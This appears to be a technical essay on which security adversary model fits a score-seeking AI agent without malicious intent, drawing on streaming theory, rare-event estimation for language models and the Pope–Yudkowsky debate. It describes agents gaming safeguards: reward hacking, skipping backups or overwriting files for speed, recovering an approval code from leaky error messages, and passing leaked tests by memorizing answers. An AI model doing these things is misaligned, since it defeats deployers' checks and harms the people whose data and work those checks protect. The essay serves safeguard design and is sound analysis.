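# Which security adversary model fits an optimizing agent that has no malicious intent

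## The agent, the safeguard and the standard adversary models

An adversary model is a description of what a system's opponent knows, what it can do and what resources it has. Security engineers, who also call it a threat model, write one down before they claim that a system is secure, because a lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a locksmith. Algorithm theorists also use adversary models, usually without a malicious opponent in mind, to specify the inputs on which an algorithm must give the right answer.

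Software agents built on language models fit neither of the two uses well. Such an agent gets a task and a score. It tries something, reads the score, verdict or error message that comes back (its task feedback) and tries again until time or money runs out. Suppose it has to shorten a nightly maintenance job and is scored on running time. If it skips the backup to make the job faster, the missing backup is a by-product and not the agent's goal. In other cases the harmful step is a means, as when an agent overwrites a colleague's file because the file is preventing a test from passing. Here, an agent without malicious intent is one for which harm is only ever a by-product or a means of scoring well.

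Here, a safeguard is whatever the agent's deployers put between it and the world, whether a checker, a filter, a test suite, a rule or a learned grader. How strong an opponent should a safeguard withstand? An opponent who finds flaws only by chance seems too weak to represent an agent that searches, and an expert attacker who can read the source code seems too strong.

### Actions, failures and a running example

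Write $A$ for the set of actions open to the agent and $H$ for the harmful ones among them. The safeguard $G$ approves or blocks each action. The actions that matter are those that are harmful and get through anyway, which make up the failure set:

$$F=\{a\in H : G(a)=\text{approve}\}.$$

The base distribution $P$ gives the probability that the agent would propose each action if it did not select its proposals for high scores. $P(F)$ is then the probability that one unselected proposal is harmful and approved.

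The running example is an agent that carries out 100 actions a day, with $P(F)=10^{-6}$, meaning that one in a million of its ordinary proposals is harmful yet approved. If every action were drawn from $P$, the expected number of approved harmful actions would be $100\times10^{-6}=0.0001$ a day, or one every 10,000 days (about 27 years).

That figure holds only if the agent draws its actions from $P$. An agent that drafts fifty versions of the maintenance job and submits the fastest is no longer doing so, and the fastest may well be the version without the backup. The one-in-a-million figure also doesn't specify how the safeguard fails. The safeguard could always approve a fixed set of harmful actions, or it could miss each harmful action at random with a small probability. These two cases have the same average failure rate but behave very differently when the agent searches over many actions.

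### Three adversaries and their guarantees

The cleanest definitions come from two corners of algorithm theory. An online algorithm has to answer each request before it sees the next. A streaming algorithm processes a long sequence of data with far less memory than the sequence would fill. Both often toss coins, and in both the definition of a correct algorithm turns on what the source of the inputs knows about those coins. A safeguard fits the same mould: it answers the question "is this action harmful?" again and again, and the wrong answer that counts is an approval of something in $H$. (In the streaming games any wrong answer is a loss. A safeguard that blocks a harmless action has made a mistake as well, but one that belongs under its cost.)

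If the safeguard tosses coins or keeps records, its failure set can change from one attempt to the next, so write $F_t$ for the failure set at attempt $t$. Let $q$ be the number of attempts and $\delta$ the probability of failure that the deployer will tolerate. The weakest guarantee is an average:

$$\Pr_{a\sim P}[a\in F_t]\le\varepsilon .$$

No adversary appears in it. It is a statement about ordinary proposals, and the running example satisfies it with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

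The oblivious adversary comes next. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, defined it as one that must construct its whole sequence of requests before the algorithm makes a move. The guarantee against it is

$$\forall (a_1,\dots,a_q)\in A^q:\quad \Pr\big[\exists t\le q:\ a_t\in F_t\big]\le\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the safeguard's coin tosses. The order matters: first the sequence, then the coins. "Oblivious" is a slightly misleading name, because this adversary is neither ignorant nor mild. It may construct its sequence with the algorithm's full description in front of it. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, describe the corresponding streaming setting as "worst-case but fixed in advance". What the adversary lacks is any view of how the coins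 fell.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues then let the adversary react. In each round it picks an input, the algorithm publishes its response, and the adversary takes note of the response before it picks again. Write $z_t$ for the response to attempt $t$. A black-box adaptive adversary is a strategy $S$ that turns the history into the next attempt:

$$\forall S:\quad \Pr\big[\exists t\le q:\ a_t\in F_t\big]\le\delta,\qquad a_t=S(a_1,z_1,\dots,a_{t-1},z_{t-1}).$$

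The white-box adversary, which Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, introduced for streams, sees more. After each round it gets the response, the algorithm's internal state $D_t$ and the random bits $R_t$ that the algorithm has just used. The inequality stays as it was, and only the strategy has more to work with:

$$a_t=S\big((a_i,z_i,D_i,R_i)_{i<t}\big).$$

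Even here, the adversary can see past random draws but not the next one, because the algorithm draws $R_t$ after the adversary has committed to $a_t$.

The adversary's computing power is a separate assumption, and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues mostly leave it unlimited. *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) limits it in the white-box game. For a fixed time bound $T$, an algorithm is robust if no adversary within that bound can win with non-negligible probability. In the formulas above, "$\forall S$" becomes "$\forall S$ that runs in time at most $T$".

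A guarantee against an adversary with unlimited computing power has to rule out bad inputs, but if that power is limited, it is enough that the adversary cannot find one in time. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives an example. An algorithm that keeps about $k$ words of memory on a vector of length $n$ has only about $n^k$ possible internal states, so some pairs of different inputs must lead to the same state, and the algorithm cannot be right about both. An adversary that can run for $n^k$ steps can find these bad inputs by search, but the paper presents an algorithm that, under a cryptographic assumption, holds against every white-box adversary that is substantially slower.

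| Model | What it sees | When it chooses | Compute | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious adversary | The safeguard's description; no responses, no coin tosses | All attempts before the first response | Unlimited unless a bound $T$ is set | Any |
| Black-box adaptive adversary | The description and all earlier responses | Each attempt after the previous response | Unlimited unless a bound $T$ is set | Any |
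| White-box adversary | The description, earlier responses, stored state and past coin tosses | Each attempt after the previous response | Unlimited unless a bound $T$ is set | Any |
| The agent | Task feedback only | Each attempt after the previous feedback | Finite | A high task score |

A black-box adversary sees only responses, but its row includes the safeguard's description. This is because the guarantee covers every strategy, including those that a person could have written only by reading the safeguard's code.

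### Why the aim drops out

The last column of the table has the same entry for every adversary. Descriptions of these games give the adversary the goal of forcing a wrong answer, but the guarantee does not depend on that goal. A strategy is a function from what has happened so far to the next attempt, and the function does not include a motive. Woodruff and Zhou define a robust sampling algorithm as one that succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any strategy, "even unbounded". A bound that holds for every function of the history also holds for the functions computed by an agent that seeks a high score and intends no harm. Ben-David and colleagues likewise wanted good performance on every sequence of requests, and remarked that one can therefore think of the sequence as coming from an adversary.

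Researchers in this field often note that inputs can be adaptive without malice. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, stress that inputs can come to depend on an algorithm's internal state without an adversary, for example when one part of a large system feeds data to the algorithm, another part queries it, and a feedback loop connects the two. Woodruff and Zhou write that adaptivity "need not be malicious" and give the example of an optimization procedure that calls the same subroutine at every step.

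Their informal attack on a well-known estimator is the best illustration, because the procedure requires no malicious intent. The estimator measures the squared length of a data vector using very little memory. It gives each item a secret random sign, plus or minus one, stores signed sums of the data, and computes the estimate from their squares. The attack adds items one at a time, keeping an item if the reported estimate rises by more than a certain threshold and removing it otherwise. After $n$ items, the true squared length is at most $n$, but the estimate is at least on the order of $n^{3/2}$. With 10,000 items, the true value is at most 10,000 and the estimate is at least about a million, ignoring constant factors. The procedure is plain hill climbing, so an agent whose task score was the reported estimate could run it and ruin the estimate without knowing that there were secret signs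 to exploit.

The agent's aim still matters somewhat to the choice of model. An agent that wants only a high score will use some strategies and never others, so a guarantee over all strategies may cover many that the agent will not use. This extra coverage can make the guarantee harder to achieve, but it does not make it false.

### What secret randomness does

According to Albers's survey *Online algorithms*, the crucial difference between the three adversaries is whether they may see the outcomes of the algorithm's earlier random choices. All three know the algorithm's description, so if the algorithm makes no random choices, they have nothing more to see.

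Against a deterministic safeguard, some fixed sequence of attempts does as well as any adaptive strategy $S$. The first attempt $a_1$ does not depend on any response. The response $z_1$ follows from $a_1$ and the code, so $a_2=S(a_1,z_1)$ is also determined, and so on up to $a_q$. Anyone with the code could therefore have written out the whole sequence before the first attempt. (If $S$ is randomized, at least one outcome of its coin tosses does as well as the average.) The safeguard's internal state doesn't change this, since it also follows from the inputs and the code. Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptive adversaries are no stronger than oblivious ones against deterministic algorithms. Ajtai and colleagues note that every deterministic algorithm is robust in the white-box game, provided that it is correct on all inputs.

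In the running example, suppose the safeguard is a fixed set of rules. Since $P(F)=10^{-6}$ is greater than zero, $F$ contains at least one action. The fixed sequence that begins with that action succeeds with probability 1, so the oblivious guarantee fails for every $\delta$ below 1, and so do the other two guarantees. Limiting the adversary's computing time doesn't help, because a strategy with the bad action written into it needs almost no computation. The cryptographic results avoid this problem by having the algorithm draw something at random *after* the strategy is settled, so the adversary can only begin its search after the draw.

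The three adversary models give different results when the safeguard's errors are random. Suppose that one in a hundred ordinary proposals is harmful and that the safeguard misses one harmful action in 10,000, so that one proposal in a million is harmful and gets through. Suppose also that the misses come from a secret list, drawn once at installation, which includes each harmful action independently with probability $10^{-4}$. An oblivious adversary that fixes the day's 100 different harmful actions in advance gets at least one through with probability $1-(1-10^{-4})^{100}$, just under 1 per cent. A black-box adaptive adversary does no better at getting its first action through, because the entries are independent and a refusal of one action gives no information about the next. But once an action succeeds, the adversary can repeat it for the rest of the year. A white-box adversary reads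 the list and, if it has any entries, succeeds at the first attempt.

If the safeguard draws fresh randomness for every action, the white-box adversary loses its advantage. It may study every past draw, but its next harmful attempt still gets through with probability $10^{-4}$, the same as any other adversary's. Access to the safeguard's internal state is therefore dangerous when the safeguard stores randomness and reuses it. Hassidim and colleagues mention a similar brute-force remedy for streaming algorithms, which runs as many independent copies as there will be queries and uses each copy to answer only one. They also show its drawback, which is that memory grows in proportion to the number of queries, whereas against an oblivious adversary it grows only with the logarithm.

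Hidden bits also weaken the lower bounds on memory that theorists can prove. For a family of estimation problems in the white-box game, Woodruff and Zhou show that an algorithm with $k$ bits hidden from the adversary needs memory of at least the order of $n/2^k$. Ten hidden bits lower this bound by a factor of about a thousand, but the result does not imply that any algorithm achieves it.

These models fit the agent awkwardly, because it has usually not read the safeguard's code. Ben-David and colleagues define a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, which suggests treating the unknown rules as if someone had drawn them at random from the rules that might have been written. Woodruff and Zhou describe a similar case in search engines, where the ranking method is public but its parameters are hidden. Website owners who want a better ranking try to work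 out the parameters, which sometimes harms other owners, though not always on purpose. Under this treatment, however, the probability comes from somebody's judgement about which rules were likely, rather than from coins the safeguard tossed. A learned grader's weights result from random training, so the modeller has to choose whether to count them as part of the description, which the adversary knows, or as a stored secret, which it does not know.

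### Coverage and cost

Write $\Sigma$ for the set of strategies over which a guarantee runs and $S^*$ for the strategy that the agent in fact follows. A model covers the agent if $S^*\in\Sigma$. An oblivious adversary is an adaptive one that pays no attention to the responses, and a black-box adversary is a white-box one that does not look inside, so

$$\Sigma_{\text{oblivious}}\subset\Sigma_{\text{black-box}}\subset\Sigma_{\text{white-box}} .$$

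A guarantee over a set implies the same guarantee over any subset, and is at least as hard to provide. So an adversary model fits when it contains $S^*$ and requires little beyond that.

Streaming theory quantifies the difference in one domain. Consider counting the distinct items in a stream to within 10 per cent, with a billion possible items. With constants and small factors left out, the bounds that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues list come to about 130 bits of memory for a stream fixed in advance and about 1,300 against a black-box adaptive adversary. If that adversary is limited to polynomial time and a cryptographic assumption holds, the figure drops back to about 130. A deterministic algorithm, which would be safe against any adversary, needs on the order of a billion bits. Woodruff and Zhou report that against white-box adversaries with unlimited computing power, even a rough estimate,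 within any constant factor, takes memory proportional to the number of possible items. Against polynomial-time white-box adversaries, an algorithm can use less memory, but its estimate is much coarser.

None of these figures carries over to a safeguard on an agent, where the burden is useful actions blocked, delays and reviewers' hours. The ordering does carry over, because it follows from the inclusions. The streaming results also show that the steps can be very uneven. Adaptivity multiplied the figure by ten, a realistic limit on computation removed that increase, and requiring that there be no bad inputs at all multiplied it by millions.

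The agent adjusts each attempt to the last piece of feedback, so in general $S^*$ lies outside the oblivious set. The exception is a deterministic safeguard, where the oblivious guarantee already implies the adaptive ones, which is also why it is so hard to get. If the agent sees only task feedback, $S^*$ lies in the black-box set. If it can also read a stored key or seed, only the white-box set covers $S^*$. Even the black-box set contains far more strategies than are needed to cover the agent, since it includes the strategy that starts with the one action in $F$ that nobody has found yet.

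## The view that accidents are chance events or oblivious inputs

The least demanding model has no adversary. It treats harm from an agent without malicious intent as accidents that occur with some frequency. The deployer estimates the probability of failure, $P(F)$, calculates the risk over the planned number of actions, and compares it with the risk they are willing to accept. On this view, an undiscovered harmful action adds almost nothing to the total risk if the agent almost never proposes it.

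There is a good case for treating accidents as chance events. An agent with no interest in harm has no reason to seek out the failure set. The frequency of failure also gives a deployer information that the adversarial guarantees can't. Suppose one fixed set of rules lets through one harmful action per million ordinary proposals, and another lets through one in ten. Both fail the oblivious guarantee, as does any fixed set of rules with a gap, but a deployer needs to know which set is in place before deciding whether to switch the agent on.

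### A year of ordinary use

The agent in the running example carries out 36,500 actions a year. If each one comes from $P$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approved harmful action in a year is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{36{,}500}\approx 0.036,$$

or about 3.6 per cent. Independence between the actions hardly matters to this figure. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 3.65 per cent, however the actions depend on one another. If the agent runs much the same job every night, its failures will come in clumps, so a clean year is somewhat likelier and a bad year is worse. What the calculation cannot do without is the assumption that each action has the distribution $P$.

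Suppose the deployer will accept a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The rate per action then has to satisfy

$$p\le 1-0.99^{1/36{,}500}\approx 2.75\times10^{-7},$$

about one in 3.6 million, so the safeguard has to let through 3.6 times less than it does now. A firm that runs a thousand copies of the agent and wants 1 per cent for the whole fleet needs a rate a thousand times lower again. At the present rate it should expect 36 or 37 failures a year.

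The expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are nearly equal only when both are small. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) conflates the two for a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is about 63 per cent.

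### Estimating rates too small to observe

A tester needs about 10.9 million trials without a failure, some 300 years of work for one agent, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $2.75\times10^{-7}$. Estimating a rate takes more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million samples.

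The research on cheaper methods has a convenient starting point in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They posed the general problem: given a distribution of inputs, a model and a yes-or-no property of its output, estimate the probability of "yes" when it is far too small to show up in a random sample. One of their two approaches is importance sampling. The tester draws from a different distribution $Q$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each draw:

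$$P(F)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\,\mathbf{1}[a\in F]\right].$$

In the running example, suppose that $Q$ makes every action in $F$ a thousand times more likely. Ten thousand draws then produce about ten failures, each with weight 1/1,000, so the estimate is $\tfrac{10}{10{,}000}\times\tfrac{1}{1{,}000}=10^{-6}$. Direct sampling would need ten million draws to produce as many failures.

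Their other approach records the model's internal activations on $n$ ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them into $n^2$ artificial records. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare output, without searching for a failing input.

Wu and Hilton tried both methods on transformers of one, two and four layers, where the rare event was that a particular token became the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities by running $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and kept tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was then limited to $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find anything. Importance sampling did best, and the recombination method also beat ordinary sampling. The experiment is very different from the case of an agent that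 deletes files, because the models were tiny, each event was a single token, and the input tokens were independent of one another.

They also give a case in which finding a failure is infeasible but estimating its probability is easy. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input (a cryptographic fingerprint), nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability. Failures of this kind would fit the chance view best, because an agent with finite compute could not find them by searching either.

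Later work has found weak points in both approaches. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no failing input for the rarest events and so returns an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method avoids zeros, but uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and the method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three small models and about equally well on the third when they penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly the same. The recombination method's upward bias could make it the better choice where underestimates do much more harm, as may well be true for a deployer who fears a deleted backup more than a false alarm.

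*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a subtler problem, under-coverage, in which $Q$ produces many failures but few of those that make up much of the failure probability under $P$. If half the probability of $F$ lies in a region that $Q$ rarely samples, most runs will give an estimate of about half the true rate, with no sign of the error in the sample.

There are also gains on larger models, though the rates are less extreme. Angell and colleagues build $Q$ by steering a model's internal activations towards harmful answers, and estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95 per cent of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting the sampling budget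 towards unfinished answers that seem likely to produce the rare event.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. They treat the rare event as the last in a series of nested, increasingly severe events and multiply the conditional probabilities, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, though, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

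All of these methods also need a way to recognize failures. This is difficult when testing a safeguard, because $F$ consists of exactly the harmful actions that the safeguard judged harmless. Measuring $P(F)$ therefore requires a better judge of harm than the safeguard, at least during the test. Angell and colleagues list the fallibility of their model-based judge as a limitation.

### From a small test to a large deployment

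Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how to predict failures in a deployment far larger than the test. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

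which is the yearly figure above if every $p_i$ is $10^{-6}$. In practice the $p_i$ differ enormously, and much of the risk often lies in the few largest.

Their forecast therefore concentrates on the top of the range. They turn each probability into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect a nearly straight line in this region:

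$$\log\Pr[\psi_i>\psi]\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0 .$$

Setting the left side to $\log(1/n)$ and solving for $\psi$ gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ queries, even when $n$ is much larger than the number of test queries.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast risks in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. For the chance of at least one bad output, forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20 (1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). With an error that large, a forecast of 3.6 per cent could mean a true risk of 0.2 per cent or 72 per cent. This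 is much better than no forecast, but it is of little use to a deployer with a 1 per cent target.

Real traffic allows a more direct check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymized ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast. Across three releases and 20 categories of misbehaviour, forecasts and later measurements correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, the method did not beat the naive guess that each rate would stay the same, largely because many rates barely changed.

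The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well by means that the designers did not intend). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the outcome was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and calculate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, score-seeking was not the main cause of the error. In the running example, a true rate five times the estimate would raise the yearly risk from 3.6 to 17 per cent, and one 21 times the estimate would raise it to 54 per cent.

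The threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003 per cent, or three in 100,000. If the same threshold applied to the agent's actions, a failure with a rate just below it could go unnoticed before release and still have a two-in-three chance of occurring within a year. The main study also left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it measured chat more than work in which an agent retries after failing.

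### A program fixed before the tests

The oblivious version of the view asks for less. It doesn't need to know how the agent chooses its proposals, only that the agent chooses them before the safeguard tosses its coins. Suppose the agent writes a program that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and the safeguard is a suite of 100 tests drawn at random from those inputs and kept secret. The program passes with probability

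$$0.95^{100}\approx0.006,$$

or about 0.6 per cent. The figure would be the same for a saboteur who knew exactly how the tester would draw the tests.

It also holds up when the agent makes a limited number of attempts. If the agent writes fifty such programs and submits them together, seeing no results until the end, the chance that at least one passes the same 100 tests is at most $50\times0.6$, or 30 per cent. Using 167 tests brings that bound back below 1 per cent, compared with the 90 needed for a single program. The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of programs.

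The tests limit what the guarantee covers. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 100 tests about 90 per cent of the time. A maintenance job that skips the backup only on one unusual type of disk would probably pass too. Catching an error rate of one in a million with 99 per cent probability takes about 4.6 million tests, so the secret suite has the same shortage of samples as the frequency estimate.

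### Pope's objection to the security mindset

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, has given the most general argument for leaving adversaries out of the analysis. He criticizes the "security mindset", the habit of looking for how every design will break, which Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends for work on AI alignment. Pope thinks this recommendation assumes that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment problems are hard, and he sees little reason to believe that. He argues that most fields are unlike computer security, that machine learning has strange results that fit no older field, and that a security engineer's methods would be a bad way to raise a child. Yudkowsky replies that powerful optimization can find flaws without any attacker.

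Pope's central point is that training has no adversary who adapts. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. A training technique that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time doesn't decay like this, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, will not change its tendencies to defeat the technique. The laws of training are not "thinking back", a phrase that Pope and one of his critics both use. Users do attack deployed models, but Pope stresses that the attack comes from the user. ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules.

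His one concession is that a misaligned AI would reason in response to what people do, and that the security mindset would be appropriate towards such a system. He denies only that this future possibility makes present research on training adversarial.

The critic accepted that training has no wish to trick anyone, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and argued that people must be careful what they search for. The exchange doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its program after each failed test, which adapts without being an opponent. Pope's 99 per cent defence weakens because later attempts respond to earlier outcomes, and this agent's attempts do too. His argument establishes that the general tendencies of gradient descent are fixed in advance, like an oblivious adversary's inputs, but it doesn't apply to everything a trained agent does with feedback.

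### Where the independence fails

Both versions of the view depend on the agent's proposals having nothing to do with where the safeguard fails. For the frequency estimate the condition has an exact form. Let $Q$ now be the distribution of the actions that the agent submits after choosing among its proposals, and let $w(a)=Q(a)/P(a)$ be the factor by which choosing makes an action likelier. Since $w$ averages 1 under $P$,

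$$Q(F)=P(F)+\operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(a),\mathbf{1}[a\in F]\big).$$

Selection is not harmful in itself. An agent that picks the most neatly formatted of its drafts leaves the rate at one in a million if neat drafts are no more likely than others to be harmful and approved. An agent with a strong aversion to harm makes the covariance negative, so its real rate is lower than the estimate. Pope's argument that what matters is whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that break it is most useful here.

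Selection for score tends to raise the rate instead whenever the harmful shortcut improves the score. Skipping the backup makes the maintenance job faster, so $w$ is large on exactly those members of $F$, and the size of the increase depends on how strongly the agent selects. One importance sampler in Wu and Hilton's paper draws inputs with probability proportional to $P(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$, where $s$ is the model's score for the rare output and $T$ sets how sharply to favour high scores. With the task score in place of $s$, the formula describes an agent that trades score against departure from its usual behaviour. The agent submits what it finds without the $P/Q$ weighting that the tester uses to recover the rate in ordinary use.

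Evidence from language models suggests that failures have enough structure for this to matter. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that a small set of inputs caused most of the errors. On one problem, about 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning where the failures were, the researchers cut the number of samples needed for an estimate by a factor of up to 156. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without any attempt to get round the safety training. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$ in the worst of the 25 versions. Neither experiment involved a safeguard on an agent, but in both a modest search found inputs where failure was much more likely, and in the second the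 rewording wasn't aimed at finding them.

A defender of the frequency view can reply that the tester should then measure $Q$ instead of $P$, by running the agent with its drafts, retries and scoring in place. Williams and colleagues partly do this, since the candidate model writes its own replies in realistic contexts. The reply is sound, but the resulting rate applies only to that agent with that score and that number of attempts, and a longer time limit or a larger reward for speed makes it out of date. Each trial also becomes a whole search, which further reduces an already small sample.

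The secret tests have a different weakness. The 0.6 per cent figure holds only while the program is independent of which tests were drawn, and an agent that sees its results and retries on the same tests soon produces programs that depend on them. In the extreme case the tests leak, and a program that stores the 100 correct answers passes every time, although it may be wrong on every other input.

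## The view that the agent is a black-box adaptive adversary with a query budget

An agent that reads its test results and tries again behaves, step for step, like the black-box adaptive adversary of streaming theory. On this view, the safeguard should therefore withstand every black-box adaptive strategy that stays within a query budget $q$, even strategies the agent would never use. The budget is the number of attempts with feedback that the deployer allows.

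The main advantage of this view is that the deployer doesn't have to predict which actions the agent would submit, as a frequency estimate requires. A guarantee over all strategies depends on how much each response reveals and on the query budget, which the deployer can set and enforce (for example, a scorer can refuse requests after the 100th).

### What a score is worth

Suppose a safeguard allows a destructive command only with an approval code of 20 characters, each one of 62 letters and digits. There are $62^{20}$ possible codes, or about $7\times10^{35}$. An agent that learns only whether each guess is right may have to try them all, which would take about $2\times10^{19}$ years at a billion guesses a second.

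Now suppose the error message also shows how many leading characters are correct. The agent changes the first character until the count goes up, which takes at most 62 guesses, then keeps it and moves on to the second. It finds the whole code in at most $62\times20=1{,}240$ guesses, and in about 600 on average. At 100 actions a day, the agent in the running example would have the code in under two weeks. The chance that a single random guess succeeds is still $1.4\times10^{-36}$, so the safeguard would have looked perfect on a frequency estimate.

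The deployer can limit the query budget or reveal less in each reply. With 100 guesses, the agent typically finds three or four of the 20 characters, and its chance of finding all 20 is below one in a trillion. If the reply to a failed guess is only "wrong", adapting gives the agent no advantage, because every guess before the first success gets the same reply and the agent could have written down its list of guesses in advance.

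The same counting works in general. Take a strategy $S$ that tosses no coins. Each possible sequence of responses determines the sequence of attempts that $S$ makes when it sees those responses. If there are at most $N$ possible sequences of responses, and the safeguard fails against any attempts fixed in advance with probability at most $\delta$, then

$$\Pr[S\text{ succeeds}]\le N\delta ,$$

since $S$ can succeed only if one of $N$ fixed sequences does. Up to the first success, a bare verdict on the code gives $N=1$. A score between 0 and 10,000 can multiply $N$ by 10,001 with every attempt. The bound is crude, and for long runs of detailed feedback it says nothing, but it explains why some of the remedies below work.

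### Streams with a feedback loop

Hassidim and colleagues, who were studying streaming algorithms rather than agents, describe a feedback loop between parts of one system with no adversary in it. An agent and its scorer closely match this loop, because the score shapes the agent's next draft, which the scorer then judges.

Such a loop can greatly increase the memory an algorithm needs. In *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021) constructed, for every number $w$, a streaming problem that takes at least $w$ units of memory against an adaptive adversary but only on the order of $\log^2 w$ if the stream is fixed in advance. If $w$ is a million, that is a million units against about 400, ignoring constants. The stream begins with a set of data records, and the rest spells out questions about those records, one after another. They show that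 an algorithm with little memory that answered all these questions correctly would also give correct answers about the population the records came from, which earlier results had ruled out for long runs of adaptive questions.

Kaplan and colleagues designed their problem to be hard. Many ordinary problems are much easier to protect against the feedback loop, because the correct answer seldom changes. The number of distinct items in a stream of a million can grow by a tenth at most about 145 times, so an algorithm that publishes a new figure only when it has to gives an adversary about 145 new figures instead of a million. Hassidim and colleagues run many copies of an ordinary algorithm, each with its own random choices. After every item, their method counts the copies that disagree with the published figure, adds a little noise to the count, and checks whether it reaches about half. If it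 doesn't, the method repeats the figure. If it does, the method publishes a noisy median of the copies' answers. The noise hides what any one copy's random choices contributed, and the number of copies has to grow only with the square root of the number of changes. Kaplan and colleagues' problem shows that no method can do much better than the square root on every problem.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs* (Ben-Eliezer, Eden and Onak, 2021) defines robustness with an explicit query budget. The adversary of a $q$-query robust algorithm may send any number of items but sees the output at most $q$ times. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's construction needs a number of copies of the underlying algorithm proportional to $\sqrt q$, so a budget 100 times larger requires 10 times as many copies. Under this definition, a deployer should count every time the agent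 sees a result, but not attempts whose results it never sees.

For some problems, robustness to an adaptive adversary now takes almost no extra memory. Plain hill climbing can ruin a standard estimate of a vector's squared length. For the same quantity, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that stays accurate against any adaptive adversary. Its memory grows with the required accuracy as in the classical setting, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the stream may delete items as well as add them.

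### Questions to a hidden sample

The theory is most directly useful for one safeguard, secret tests. The firm cares about how often the agent's program is right on all the inputs it will ever receive, and the tests are a sample of those inputs. The score on each submission is therefore an estimate of the program's accuracy on all inputs. Adaptive data analysis studies how far such estimates can be trusted when the choice of what to estimate next depends on earlier results. The field grew out of a concern about scientists testing one hypothesis after another on the same data.

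Write $\mathcal D$ for the population, $n$ for the number of sampled records and $f_1,\dots,f_k$ for the questions, where $f_j(\mathcal D)$ is the true fraction of the population with some property and $a_j$ is the answer given. The number of questions $k$ plays the part of the budget $q$. If somebody fixes all the questions before drawing the sample, and the answers are simply the sample's own fractions, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

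$$\Pr\big[\exists j\le k:\ |a_j-f_j(\mathcal D)|>\alpha\big]\le 2k\,e^{-2\alpha^2 n}.$$

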